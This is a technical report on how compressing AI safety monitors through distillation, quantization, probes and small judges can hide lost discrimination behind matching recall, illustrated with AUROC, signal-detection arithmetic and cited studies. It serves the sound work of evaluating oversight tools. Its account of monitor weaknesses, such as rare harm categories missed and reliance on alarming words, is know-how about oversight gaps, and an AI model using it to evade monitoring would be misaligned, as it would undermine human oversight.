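# How threshold metrics can hide lost discrimination in compressed safety monitors

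## Safety monitors, their scores and why they are compressed

A safety monitor is a model or classifier that scores an AI system's inputs, outputs or actions and raises an alarm when the score passes a threshold. Companies that run large language models use monitors to block requests for help with weapons or cyberattacks, and to watch AI agents, which are language models that run in a loop and act through software tools. Many of the stronger monitors are large language models. Running one on every exchange is expensive, so developers look for cheaper replacements.

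In a typical case, a company uses a large judge model to check every exchange between its chatbot and the public. The judge flags 90% of the harmful exchanges in a test set, but it costs too much to run. An engineer trains a small model on the judge's verdicts, finds that it also flags 90%, and proposes replacing the judge with it. In this report, "teacher" means any original monitor and "student" means its cheaper replacement. Whether the 90% figure supports the replacement depends on what a monitor outputs and what the figure measures.

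### What a monitor reads and returns

Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026), in *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, define a monitor by which part of the transcript it reads, at which messages it gives a score, and the function that turns what it reads into that score. Their own monitors rate suspicion from 1 to 10 and average the ratings over several samples from the same model. They treat the threshold, the score at which a monitor raises an alarm, as a setting that depends on how many false alarms reviewers have time to check. A lower threshold catches more harm but also sends reviewers more harmless cases.

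Some monitors look for misuse, such as a user seeking help with something harmful. Others look for misbehaviour by the AI itself, such as an agent sabotaging its assigned work. *How Useful Is Cross-Domain Generalization for Training LLM Monitors?* (Martin and Roger, 2026) studies both. Developers usually build misbehaviour monitors by writing instructions for a general-purpose model, while for misuse they also train specialised classifiers.

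A language model produces text, so a monitor built on one needs a way to turn its output into a score. Martin and Roger tell the model to answer 1 or 0, then divide the probability it gives to "1" by the total probability it gives to the two answers. This doesn't work if the model reasons at length before answering, because the probability then no longer reflects its confidence. In that case they ask it to state a score between 0 and 100. Other monitors return only a verdict, as did the prompted judges that Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) built from Google's Gemini models in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*. Without a score, there is no threshold to adjust, and an outsider can learn much less about how the monitor ranks its cases.

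### What monitoring costs

Cunningham, Peng and colleagues at Anthropic report in *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use* that using Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model, as a safety filter for the larger Claude 3.5 Sonnet adds about 25% to inference cost (the cost of running a trained model). Kramár and colleagues estimate that a monitor as capable as the model it checks could double the cost. Almost all of this money is spent on harmless traffic, because the monitor has to score everything and harmful requests are so rare that Cunningham and Peng's team leave them out of their cost formula.

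The possible savings in compute are large. The first system of this type that Anthropic's researchers built added an estimated 23% to compute, which made it less practical to deploy. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) first tests a single larger classifier that reads each answer together with its question. This classifier was more robust but used 50% more compute than the first system. The paper's final system uses about one fortieth of the larger classifier's compute. A monitor that needs very little compute scores everything and passes the suspicious cases, about 5.5% of traffic, to a monitor that needs more. In a month-long trial on production traffic, this cascade flagged 0.05% of queries.

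Overhead figures like these depend on assumptions about traffic and prices. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), the paper on the first system, took the average length of 1,000 sampled production exchanges in tokens (the word fragments that language models process) and multiplied it by the list price for each model size. A company with longer prompts or a different ratio of input to output would get a different figure.

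### Four kinds of cheap monitor

Compression, in the broad sense that matters here, is any way of making a monitor cheaper. Four kinds of product come out of it.

The engineer's student in the opening case is a distilled classifier, a small model trained to reproduce the output of a large one, called the teacher. In *A Reproducible, License-Aware Distillation Recipe for CPU-Deployable Safety Classification*, da Cruz Filho, Neves and colleagues (2026) used Llama Guard 3 8B, Meta's open model with 8 billion parameters, as the teacher. It is a guard model, which reads a safety policy and answers "safe" or "unsafe". They used it to label about 97,000 prompts, then trained students with about 4 million to 500 million parameters on those labels. On an ordinary desktop processor, one student with 66 million parameters answers in about 24 milliseconds, while a full guard model takes seconds.

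A developer can also keep the guard model and shrink it. Quantization stores the model's weights at lower numerical precision, and pruning removes parts of the network. Fedorov, Plawiak and colleagues (2024) did both in *Llama Guard 3-1B-INT4*. They cut 4 of the model's 16 layers, narrowed the rest, stored the weights in 4 bits each, and reduced the output layer from 128,000 possible tokens to the 20 that a guard model uses. Then they distilled from a larger guard model to recover lost quality. The compressed model takes up 440 MB, compared with 2.8 GB for the ordinary version, and runs on a phone.

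An activation probe is much smaller still. It reads the monitored model's internal activations, the intermediate numbers the model already computes as it processes text. The simplest kind, a linear probe, multiplies each activation by a learned weight, adds the results and converts the sum into a score between 0 and 1. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham and colleagues calculate that, for a model with 27 billion parameters, a probe on every layer needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, compared with about 8 billion for one pass through a separate classifier with 4 billion parameters. Google DeepMind has deployed probes on Gemini, and Kramár and colleagues report running costs less than one ten-thousandth of those of the language-model judges they used for comparison.

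Probes need access to a model's internals and separate training for each model, a practical drawback that *D²-Monitor* (2026) describes in a comparison with a small Llama Guard. A guard model works on text and can serve any number of different systems, but it adds a model call to every request. Where the internals are accessible, probes can add very little load. Spanioli and David (2026), in *GateWatch*, ran 1,000 classifiers at once, each a small logic circuit over features of the activations, and kept 97–98% of normal throughput.

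The last kind, the small prompted judge, needs no training. A developer writes instructions for a cheap general-purpose model and asks it for a score. In *ORBIT* (2026), a framework for testing systems made of several agents, GPT-5 Nano receives one action at a time, without the preceding conversation, and returns a suspicion score from 0 to 1. By default, the system blocks actions that score 0.5 or above. Cost also affects the choice of judge among frontier models. *Constitutional Black-Box Monitoring for Scheming in LLM Agents* (2026) dropped Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 as too expensive and used three cheaper frontier models.

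### Counting errors at one threshold

At a fixed threshold, every test case is a true positive, false positive, true negative or false negative. Da Cruz Filho and colleagues report the count of each for their teacher and for a student built on Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small open language model. They tested on 5,761 harmful and 600 harmless prompts, with a threshold of 0.5 throughout.

| Monitor | Harmful, flagged | Harmful, missed | Harmless, flagged | Harmless, passed |
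|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher (Llama Guard 3 8B) | 4,241 | 1,520 | 29 | 571 |
| Student (Qwen2.5-0.5B) | 4,078 | 1,683 | 23 | 577 |

The usual measures are all ratios of these counts:

- Recall, or the true positive rate, is the share of harmful cases flagged. The teacher's is 4,241 out of 5,761, or 73.6%, and the student's is 70.8%.
- The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of harmless cases flagged: 29 out of 600, or 4.8%, for the teacher and 3.8% for the student. Recall and FPR together make up the monitor's operating point.
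- Precision is the share of alarms that are right. It comes to 99.3% for the teacher and 99.4% for the student.
- Accuracy is the share of all cases, harmful and harmless, that the monitor gets right: 75.6% and 73.2%.
- F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall). Here it is 0.846 and 0.827.

The precision looks superb, and it is mostly a product of the test set. The base rate, the share of all cases that are harmful, is 91% in this benchmark. Recall and FPR each stay within one class of cases, so a change in the mix leaves them alone, but it moves the other three a great deal. Take a million exchanges of which 1,000 are harmful, and give the teacher the same recall and FPR as before. It would flag about 736 harmful exchanges and some 48,300 harmless ones, and its precision would drop to 1.5%. (The real figure would probably be better than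 that, since the researchers weighted their harmless prompts towards ones that look harmful.)

Accuracy and F1 can mislead in cruder ways. On that same million exchanges, a monitor that never raised an alarm would be 99.9% accurate. On the benchmark, a monitor that flagged every prompt would have an F1 of 0.95, well above the teacher's. Pramod and colleagues avoid F1 for this reason and report recall with the FPR held below 10%. In *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024) assessed 32 measures and found that only F1 failed both of their requirements: that the correct probabilities should earn the best expected score, and that a measure should either be purely statistical or weigh the consequences of errors properly.

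### Moving the threshold

The student in the table misses more harmful prompts than its teacher and raises fewer false alarms. It may be worse at telling harmful prompts from harmless ones, or 0.5 may be a stricter threshold on its scale than on the teacher's, since raising any monitor's threshold lowers both its detection rate and its false-alarm rate. The difference in false alarms is only six prompts, and the confidence intervals overlap. The four columns are not enough to tell which explanation is right.

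More thresholds would help. The ROC curve (for "receiver operating characteristic", a name from signal processing) plots recall against FPR as the threshold moves through all its possible values. Each operating point is one dot on that curve. The area under it, the AUROC, has a convenient meaning that Gneiting and Walz (2019), in *Receiver operating characteristic (ROC) movies, universal ROC (UROC) curves*, spell out. Pick one harmful case and one harmless case at random, and write S+ and S- for their scores. Then

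AUROC = P(S+ > S-) + 0.5 P(S+ = S-)

The AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen harmful case scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, with ties counted as half. Suppose three harmful cases score 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, and two harmless ones score 0.6 and 0.1. Of the six possible pairs, the harmful case scores higher in four, ties in one and scores lower in one (0.4 against 0.6), so the AUROC is 4.5 ÷ 6 = 0.75. A perfect monitor has an AUROC of 1, and a monitor whose scores are unrelated to harm has an AUROC of 0.5.

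AUROC measures how reliably a monitor scores harmful cases above harmless ones, regardless of the threshold. Statisticians call this discrimination. Their definition applies to monitors unchanged because it requires only a score and a yes-or-no label for each case.

Calibration is separate from discrimination and concerns whether scores, read as probabilities, match what happens. In the standard example, given in the medical paper *Measuring the performance of prediction models to personalize treatment choice*, 30% of patients with a predicted risk of 30% go on to have the event. A model can have either property without the other. Van Calster and colleagues imagine dividing every probability from an ovarian cancer model by 100. The order of the patients and the AUROC stay the same, but the model's predictions would now count against advanced surgery for a woman at extremely high risk. A monitor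 whose scores were divided by 100 would likewise rank cases as well as before, but it would flag nothing at a threshold of 0.5. Conversely, a monitor that gave every case the base rate as its score would be right on average but could not tell any two cases apart.

Recall at a fixed threshold therefore depends on both how well the monitor ranks examples and where the threshold falls among its scores. Compression can change either. The engineer measured 90% recall for both the teacher and the student, but matching recall at one threshold does not show that the student ranks examples as well as the teacher does.

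## How two monitors with equal recall can rank differently

The engineer's matching 90% recall figures cover only harmful cases, so they don't show which monitor ranks better. The engineer could also compare the monitors on accuracy or F1, on recall and FPR together, or on the whole ROC curve. A student that ranks worse than its teacher can match it on all of these except the ROC curve. Most of the argument is arithmetic and applies to any classifier that outputs scores, but the experiments used ordinary classifiers and language models doing other tasks, not safety monitors.

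### Equal recall

A monitor that flags everything has 100% recall but cannot distinguish between any two cases. The engineer could match the teacher's 90% recall by flagging nine in ten exchanges at random.

Real students fail less drastically. Suppose a monitor's scores for harmless and harmful exchanges are both normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, and the harmful exchanges have a higher mean score. The distance between the two means, in standard deviations, is d' ("d-prime"). AUROC is then Φ(d'/√2), where Φ(x) is the share of a standard normal distribution below x. A teacher with d' = 3 has an AUROC of 0.983, and a student with d' = 2 has an AUROC of 0.921.

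For 90% recall, each monitor's threshold must be 1.28 standard deviations below its mean harmful score, because 90% of a normal distribution lies above that point. With the harmless mean at 0, the teacher's threshold is 3 − 1.28 = 1.72 and the student's is 2 − 1.28 = 0.72. The teacher's threshold is exceeded by 4.3% of harmless scores, and the student's by 23.6%.

| | Teacher (d' = 3) | Student (d' = 2) |
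|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.983 | 0.921 |
| Recall at the chosen threshold | 90% | 90% |
| FPR at that threshold | 4.3% | 23.6% |
| False alarms in a million exchanges, 1,000 of them harmful | about 43,000 | about 236,000 |
| Recall if FPR is held at 1% | 75% | 37% |

Both monitors catch 900 of the 1,000 harmful exchanges. A reviewer would open about 49 alarms from the teacher for each harmful exchange found, and about 263 from the student. If the company can flag at most 1% of harmless traffic, the student catches half as many harmful exchanges as the teacher. A test set containing only attacks would not reveal these differences, because the monitors differ only on the harmless cases.

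### Equal accuracy or F1

Accuracy includes the harmless cases, but it adds misses and false alarms together. When one exchange in 1,000 is harmful, the d' = 3 teacher is 95.7% accurate at its 90% recall threshold. A monitor that flags nothing is 99.9% accurate, so if the company judged by accuracy, it would switch the teacher off.

A test set with equal numbers of harmful and harmless cases removes that absurdity but not the underlying problem. On such a set, a monitor with 90% recall and a 10% FPR is 90% accurate, and so is a monitor with 81% recall and a 1% FPR. Their F1 scores are 0.90 and 0.89. If each monitor's scores are normally distributed, with the same spread for harmful and harmless cases, their AUROCs are 0.965 and 0.988, so the monitor with the slightly lower F1 is clearly better at ranking.

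Accuracy and AUROC can even rank two classifiers in opposite orders. In *AUC*, Ling, Huang and Zhang construct one classifier with 60% accuracy and an AUROC of 0.84, and another with 80% accuracy and an AUROC of 0.64. Something similar happens with trained classifiers. In *AUC Optimization vs. Error Rate Minimization*, Cortes and Mohri tested RankBoost, a method that learns from the order of pairs. On a dataset of 1,484 yeast proteins, it reached an AUROC of 0.785 and an accuracy of 45%. Published results for a rival method on the same data were an AUROC of 0.733 and an accuracy of 71%.

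Accuracy still gives some information about ranking. Cortes and Mohri calculated the average AUROC over every possible ordering of the test cases that produces a given number of errors, and found that this average rises with accuracy. AUROC varies most around the average when one class is much rarer than the other and errors are common. Their calculation treats all these orderings as equally likely, but training may make some more likely than others, so the average is a poor guide to any particular student.

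### Equal recall and equal false positive rate

Matching the teacher on both recall and FPR at one threshold is a much stronger result than matching it on recall alone. The student's precision, accuracy and F1 then also match the teacher's at any base rate, because recall, FPR and the base rate determine all three.

Recall at a fixed threshold does not determine how the cases on each side of it are ordered. As Cortes and Mohri point out, shuffling the cases above the threshold, or those below it, changes no verdicts. Ling and colleagues show how much the order can matter with an example of five positive and five negative test cases. Two classifiers each flag five cases, with one false alarm and one miss. In the first, the missed positive scores just below the threshold and the false alarm just above it, so the AUROC is 24/25. In the second, the missed positive has the lowest score of all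 and the false alarm the highest, so the AUROC is 16/25.

These two are the extremes for their operating point. *On the Geometry of Receiver Operating Characteristic and Precision-Recall Curves* (2025) makes the general point that one operating point fixes only a minimum and a maximum AUROC, and that the range narrows as the point approaches perfection. The limits come from sorting the pairs. Write H for recall and F for FPR. A flagged harmful case always outscores a harmless case that passed, and such pairs make up H(1 − F) of the total. A missed harmful case always scores below a harmless case that raised an alarm, and those pairs make up F(1 − H). All other pairs lie on the same side of the threshold and could go either way. Therefore

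H(1 − F) ≤ AUROC ≤ 1 − F(1 − H)

A student that exactly matches the teacher's 90% recall and 4.3% FPR at this threshold could have an AUROC anywhere between 0.861 and 0.996.

One such student deserves a closer look because compression can produce something close to it, for instance through training on yes-or-no labels. It copies every one of the teacher's verdicts without a mistake, but it returns only 0 or 1. At the teacher's operating point, no threshold metric can separate the two monitors. Yet all the flagged cases now have the same score, and so do all the cases that passed. Muschelli (2019), in *ROC and AUC with a Binary Predictor*, proves that, with ties counted as half, the AUROC of a 0-or-1 predictor is the average of its recall and the share of harmless cases it passes. In the notation above,

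AUROC = (1 + H − F)/2 = (1 + 0.90 − 0.043)/2 = 0.929

This is the midpoint of the range from 0.861 to 0.996, and it is also the average that Cortes and Mohri obtain over all orderings with the same misses and false alarms. So the verdict-copying student ranks cases no better than a monitor that makes the teacher's decisions and then orders the cases on each side of the threshold at random.

The lost discrimination shows up when the company changes the operating point. To cut the FPR from 4.3% to 1%, it has to discard alarms, and because their scores are tied, it can only choose among them at random. It keeps about 23% of the alarms, on harmful and harmless cases alike, so recall falls to 21%. The teacher would still catch 75% of harmful cases at that FPR. To reach 95% recall, the company would have to flag a random half of the cases the monitor passed, which would raise the FPR to 52%, compared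 with 8.8% for the teacher.

An ROC plot can hide this because most software joins the few points it has with straight lines, which Muschelli warns suggest settings a binary predictor doesn't have. The AUROC also depends on how ties are treated. Without half credit for ties, the verdict-copying student's AUROC would be 0.861 instead of 0.929. In Muschelli's own example, two commands in the statistics package Stata returned 0.604 and 0.364 for the same data.

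AUROC alone is also not always enough to compare two monitors. The d' = 2 student has a slightly lower AUROC than the verdict-copying student (0.921 against 0.929), but at a 1% FPR it catches 37% of harmful exchanges, compared with 21% for the verdict-copying student.

### Equal ROC curves

If the student's and teacher's ROC curves coincide on a test set, the student can reach every operating point the teacher can, so it has lost no ranking ability on that set.

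The first is the threshold. *Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers* (2023) notes that any strictly increasing transformation of the scores, such as the division by 100 described earlier, leaves the ROC curve unchanged. A student whose scores differ from the teacher's only by such a transformation needs just a new threshold.

Monitors with equal curves can also give different verdicts on the same exchange. If the teacher and student each miss 100 of 1,000 harmful exchanges, they may miss the same 100 or two entirely different sets. If the sets are entirely different, there are 200 flips (exchanges on which the two monitors give different verdicts) among the harmful exchanges alone. The student's misses might all concern one subject, such as requests about pathogens, that the teacher handled well.

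Finally, the curve describes only the cases used to compute it. Equal ranking performance on English chat messages is no evidence that two monitors will also match on computer code or long agent transcripts.

### Sensitivity and criterion

Psychologists faced the same problem when studying people who watch for faint signals. An observer who reports more signals may be better at noticing them or just more willing to say yes. Signal detection theory separates these two possibilities. *Detection measures for visual inspection of X-ray images of passenger baggage* explains the theory for airport screeners. Each X-ray image gives the screener some evidence that a bag holds a forbidden item. Bags with and without a forbidden item produce two overlapping distributions of evidence, and the screener reports an item when the evidence passes a personal threshold, called the criterion. For a monitor,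 the score corresponds to the evidence and the alarm threshold to the criterion.

The distance between the two distributions is the sensitivity, the d' of the worked example. Under the assumption of normal distributions with equal spread, one operating point is enough to estimate both quantities:

d' = z(H) − z(F)

c = −0.5 (z(H) + z(F))

Here z is the inverse of Φ, so it turns a proportion into a position on the standard normal scale. For example, z(0.90) = 1.28 and z(0.5) = 0. As *Mistaking imagination for reality* explains, an observer with a higher c is more conservative and tends to report that nothing is there. At c = 0, the threshold lies midway between the two distributions.

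For the teacher at 90% recall, z(H) is 1.28 and z(F) is −1.72, which gives d' = 3 and c = 0.22. The student has d' = 2 and c = −0.28. The engineer got equal recall by making the student's criterion more lenient to compensate for the lost sensitivity.

Applying the formulas to the counts that da Cruz Filho and colleagues published for Llama Guard 3 8B and its student gives d' = 2.29 and c = 0.51 for the teacher, and d' = 2.32 and c = 0.61 for the student. On this reading, the student ranks about as well as its teacher but flags less readily at a threshold of 0.5. The evidence is thin, though, because six more false alarms from the student would lower its d' to 2.21.

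Small counts cause the most trouble when a monitor raises no false alarms, because z(0) is minus infinity. Researchers usually avoid this by adding half a case to the count. With 600 harmless test cases, raising one false alarm instead of none lowers the corrected d' by about a third of a unit.

### When training moves only the criterion

Equal recall can hide lost sensitivity, and recall can also change while sensitivity stays the same. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) provides the clearest demonstration, in a study of AI agents deciding whether to act. These agents are not monitors, but their decision has the same form. Acting when action is warranted corresponds to recall, and acting when it isn't to a false alarm.

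On When2Call, a benchmark about when to use a software tool, two small open models had balanced accuracies (the average of the accuracies on the two classes) of 0.65 and 0.64, which are almost the same. One model rarely called the tool, even when it should have, while the other called it on most examples, including many where it shouldn't have. They were about equally good at separating examples that needed the tool from those that didn't, so they differed in their criterion, which is how readily they called the tool.

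Dong and colleagues then tried to move the criterion by itself. They built a test of 1,880 questions, each describing a physical situation and a tool and asking whether using the tool would be wise. For each model, they found a direction in its internal activations that separates its "yes" answers from its "no" answers. Adding that direction while the model runs, a technique called steering, makes the model more likely to answer "yes". Using the steered model as the teacher, they trained an unsteered copy, the student, to reproduce the teacher's answer probabilities on half of the questions.

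They did this with four models from three developers: Qwen3-8B, Qwen3.5-9B, gemma-3-12b and Mistral-Small-24B. On the other half of the questions, the criterion moved towards acting in all four, though the shift for gemma-3-12b fell just short of their threshold for significance. None showed a significant change in sensitivity, but that doesn't establish that sensitivity stayed the same. An equivalence test confirmed that any change was small for Qwen3.5-9B and gemma-3-12b, but was inconclusive for the other two.

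The evidence from outside their own test is firmer. They ran the students on six other benchmarks, which cover tool use, planning and whether a problem contains enough information to solve: When2Call, When2Tool, QuestBench, BFCL-miss-func, ACPBench and CaT-Bench. The criterion moved towards acting in all 23 combinations of model and benchmark that they could score. On five of the benchmarks, they could compute AUROC from the answer probabilities, without a threshold. Every change in AUROC was statistically equivalent to zero within ±0.02, and the largest was a drop of 0.012.

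Training changed Qwen3-8B's verdicts on QuestBench a great deal but hardly changed its ranking. QuestBench includes 288 pairs of maths problems, one complete and one with information removed, and the model has to say whether each problem gives enough information to answer it. Qwen3-8B gave the complete problem the higher score in 92% of pairs before training and in 93–94% afterwards. Before training, it answered "no" to both problems in 187 pairs. After training, it correctly separated 117 of those pairs and answered "yes" to both problems in 59.

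A student whose recall falls may therefore still rank as well as its teacher and need only a new threshold. The experiment does not show how often compression lowers recall without worsening ranking, because the students were the same size as their teachers and Dong and colleagues chose the steering to leave sensitivity unchanged. The margin of ±0.02 is also wide for a strong monitor. In the normal model, a fall in AUROC from 0.983 to 0.963 raises the FPR at 90% recall from 4.3% to about 11%.

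On the yes-or-no questions, most of the shift was a preference for the word "yes". When Dong and colleagues reworded the questions so that "no" meant acting, most of the shift changed sign. A monitor that answers only "1" or "0" could learn a similar preference in training, and that preference would look like a change in suspicion.

### What a d' from one threshold assumes

All the d' values above assume that harmful and harmless scores have the same spread. If the spreads differ, moving the threshold changes the estimated d' even though the ranking stays the same. Suppose a monitor's harmless scores have mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and its harmful scores have mean 3 and standard deviation 1.5. At a 1% FPR its recall is 67%, and the formula gives d' = 2.78. At a 10% FPR its recall is 87%, and the formula gives d' = 2.43. Anyone who mistook these two points for a teacher and its student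 would wrongly report a loss of sensitivity.

A tester can check the assumption by plotting z(H) against z(F) at many thresholds. If the scores are normally distributed, the plot is a straight line whose slope is the standard deviation of the harmless scores divided by that of the harmful ones, so equal spread gives a slope of 1. In *LLMs as Signal Detectors*, Cacioli (2026) ran this check on three open language models answering factual questions, using the probability a model gave its own answer as evidence that the answer was correct. The slope was below 1 in all 42 combinations of model, dataset and sampling temperature, and as low as 0.52, which means that scores varied more for correct answers than for wrong ones. The test used factual questions rather than safety monitoring, but the results give little reason to expect equal spread from a monitor built on a language model.

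Dong and colleagues found that after training, Qwen3-8B's d' on QuestBench rose by 0.72, normally a large improvement, but its AUROC fell by 0.012. The apparent gain came from the criterion moving along a curve that the equal-spread formula doesn't fit, because the formula assumes a slope of 1 and the original model's slope was 1.42.

An engineer who has a score for every test case can compute the ROC curve directly, without assuming equal spread. The one-point formula is for outsiders who have only the published counts. It can suggest whether a student has lost sensitivity or shifted its criterion, but unequal spread alone could produce a difference of a few tenths in d' between monitors at different operating points.

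## What distillation, quantization and pruning do to a monitor's scores

Compression can stretch or shift a monitor's whole score scale, which a new threshold repairs, or move cases past one another, which no threshold can undo. To separate the two effects, convert each probability of harm p to log-odds, z = log(p/(1 − p)), and write

z(student) = a × z(teacher) + b + e

The constants a and b are the same for every case, so they preserve the order of the cases as long as a is positive. The error e differs from case to case and reorders them.

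A student with a = 0.25, b = 0 and no error ranks cases exactly as its teacher does, but it gives 0.85 to a case that the teacher scores at 0.999, and so misses it at a threshold of 0.9. If instead a = 1 and the student's scores include random errors with half the standard deviation of each class's scores, a teacher's d' of 3 falls to 3/√(1 + 0.5²) = 2.68 in the student. AUROC falls only from 0.983 to 0.971, but recall at a 1% FPR falls from 75% to 64%.

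Most experiments on these effects used classifiers built for other tasks, such as sorting network traffic or predicting car crashes. The results show what compression can do to scores, but not how often it harms a safety monitor.

### Distillation from labels and from probabilities

A developer can train a student on the teacher's verdicts (hard labels) or on its probabilities (soft labels). With hard labels, y is 1 if the teacher flags the case and 0 if it doesn't, q is the student's probability of harm, and training minimises the average of

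L(hard) = −y log q − (1 − y) log(1 − q)

With soft labels, developers usually divide both models' log-odds by a temperature T and convert the results back into probabilities, p_T for the teacher and q_T for the student. Abbasi (2026), in *Unknown-Traffic Detection, Calibration and Shortcut Reliance in Distilled Encrypted-Traffic Classifiers*, uses the standard form:

L(soft) = α T² KL(p_T ‖ q_T) + (1 − α) L(true)

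KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the student's probabilities are from the teacher's and is zero when they match. L(true) is the ordinary loss on the correct labels, and α, which was 0.9 in Abbasi's experiments, sets the balance between the two terms. The factor T² keeps the first term from shrinking as T rises.

Here is what the student receives for five cases:

| Teacher's probability of harm | Hard label | Soft label, T = 1 | Soft label, T = 4 |
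|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9999 | 1 | 0.9999 | 0.91 |
| 0.999 | 1 | 0.999 | 0.85 |
| 0.60 | 1 | 0.60 | 0.53 |
| 0.40 | 0 | 0.40 | 0.47 |
| 0.001 | 0 | 0.001 | 0.15 |

Hard labels erase the difference between 0.60 and 0.9999 and exaggerate the one between 0.60 and 0.40. A student that fitted them perfectly would be the verdict-copying student described earlier. Real students don't fit perfectly, so their scores still vary among the flagged cases. The order of those scores reflects how easily the student recognises each case, and it may or may not resemble the teacher's order. Soft labels keep the teacher's order, but at T = 1 the top two cases differ by less than 0.001, so separating them barely lowers the loss, whereas a higher temperature widens that difference.

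Abbasi tested how much of a teacher's ranking of inputs a student keeps after distillation. The classifiers sort encrypted internet connections among 102 known web services, and their scores are also used to detect services absent from training. Abbasi distilled two teachers of nearly equal accuracy, each with more than 10 million parameters, into students with 101,000. Abbasi then checked whether a student's scores correlated more with its own teacher's than with the other teacher's, after subtracting the corresponding difference for a student trained without a teacher.

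Training a student on a teacher's hard labels did not shift its rank correlation towards that teacher (0.000, 95% interval −0.002 to 0.002), although the student was as accurate as the one with no teacher. At T = 4, the correlation shifted towards the student's own teacher by 0.007 for one teacher and 0.026 for the other, which are small shifts, but both intervals exclude zero. At T = 1, any shift was not detectable, because a teacher that is 96% accurate puts almost all its probability on one service. Abbasi also selected T = 1 when tuning for accuracy alone.

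Inheriting the teacher's ranking didn't always help. With a score computed from the model's outputs, the T = 4 student detected unknown services with an AUROC of 0.809, compared with 0.835 for the student with no teacher. The teachers were weak on unknown services from familiar categories, and the student became weak on them too. With a score computed from the model's internal features, the same T = 4 student's AUROC was 0.076 higher than that of the student with no teacher. Label smoothing, which needs no teacher and moves the training labels slightly away from 0 and 1, did better still. So a tester can't judge from the training method alone whether a student ranks well, because the answer can change with the part of the model that supplies the score.

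### Rare cases

Distillation can also fail on a narrow group of cases while average performance stays good. The training loss is an average, so rare cases have little weight in it. Suppose 100 of 100,000 training examples are harmful requests about pathogens, and the student gives each a 5% probability of harm. Each has a loss of −log(0.05) = 3.0, but together they raise the average by only 0.003. Lowering the average loss on all the other examples from 0.100 to 0.097 would offset that. A student too small to learn everything therefore reduces its loss more by fitting the common patterns better.

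Recall can completely hide a student's failure on a rare category of harm. Suppose a test set has 10,000 harmful cases, 100 of them about pathogens, and the teacher flags 90% of both groups. A student that flags 91% of the common cases and none of the pathogen cases has a recall of 90.1%, slightly above the teacher's 90%. AUROC falls only from 0.983 to 0.978 if the student ranks the common cases as well as the d' = 3 teacher but scores pathogen requests like harmless ones.

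This pattern has also appeared outside safety monitoring. Khan and Tiwari (2026), in *Sirius-Tiamat*, cite work by Hooker and colleagues, who found that compressed networks diverge from the originals on a narrow subset of examples even when overall accuracy matches. Abbasi's experiments suggest one reason. Abbasi planted an artificial clue that pointed to the correct service more than 90% of the time in training, then compared performance when the clue was right and when it was wrong. The gap in macro-F1 (F1 averaged over the services) was 0.10 for the teacher and 0.19 to 0.20 for the small students, whether or not they had a teacher. A small monitor might similarly rely on alarming words and miss harmful requests that avoid them, though Abbasi's experiment did not involve harm.

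Khan and Tiwari measured how well a distilled model agrees with its teacher outside the training data. The teacher, Laya, is a model with 421 million parameters that reads a text, a question and several named options, and gives each option a probability. Removing 12 of its 28 layers changed 44% of its decisions on cases like those in its training data. Training the remaining 16 layers on the full model's probabilities for 2,818 synthetic cases reduced that share to 9%. On 800 questions from public benchmarks, which look nothing like the training data, it reduced the share of changed decisions only from 62% to 45%.

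The 45% overstates the harm, because the full model was right on just 37% of the benchmark questions and many of its answers were close to a coin toss. Even so, a tester who saw only the 9% would not have expected the 45%. Khan and Tiwari also tried a milder cut of eight layers. There, distillation raised the share of changed decisions on familiar cases from 2.5% to 5.8%, while accuracy rose from 87.6% to 88.5%. A tester who looked only at accuracy would have seen an improvement and missed that the student now agreed with its teacher less often.

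### Saturated and tied scores

Software can erase a model's ranking of cases by rounding the scores when it stores them. Abbasi saved each classifier's highest class probability in float16, a 16-bit number format. Float16 has no value between about 0.9995 and 1, so the most confident scores rounded to exactly 1.0. This happened to 48% of one teacher's scores, 40% of those from a T = 4 student, 20% of those from the student with no teacher, and none of those from the label-smoothed student.

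AUROC gives only half credit for tied scores, so the rounding lowered the measured AUROC most for the most confident models and biased the comparison against the teachers. Abbasi noticed the problem late and recomputed the main results at full precision, where the conclusions held. The AUROC of a second score, which has no ceiling at 1, changed by less than 0.0001.

Ties at the highest score do the most harm at low false positive rates (FPRs). If 2% of harmless exchanges score exactly 1.0, no threshold gives an FPR between 0 and 2%. The network still computes different log-odds for these exchanges, so saving log-odds instead of probabilities would preserve the difference. An outsider who receives only the saved probabilities can't recover it.

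Low precision inside the model can have a similar effect. *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models* (Felicio, 2026) examined language models running in bf16, another 16-bit format. Their logits, the raw scores behind each token's probability, fell on a grid with steps of 0.0625 to 0.25. In the median setting, the two leading tokens tied exactly at 1.16% of positions. A monitor that compares the tokens "1" and "0" computes its log-odds as the difference between their logits. With steps of 0.125, its scores just above 0.5 could only be 0.531, 0.562 and so on, and cases that share a step would tie.

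### Judges that return a few grades

A small prompted judge often returns a grade from a short list. Six grades can preserve most of the discrimination if the judge uses all of them. For the d' = 3 teacher, with harmless scores centred on 0 and harmful ones on 3, cutting the scale at 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4 lowers the AUROC from 0.983 to 0.975, whereas a single cut at the teacher's 90% recall threshold lowers it to 0.929. The bigger loss from using six grades is in the choice of operating points. At a 1% FPR, the original scores catch 75% of harmful cases. With the grades, the company has to choose between an FPR of 0.1% with 50% recall and an FPR of 2.3% with 84% recall.

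Judges don't spread their grades evenly across the scale. In *Same Judgment, Different Scores*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) had OpenAI's GPT-5-mini grade 2,284 answers to questions on mathematics, science, coding and general tasks. It gave 78.9% of them the top grade on a scale from 0 to 5. A judge can't rank answers that it gives the same grade, however many other grades the prompt offers.

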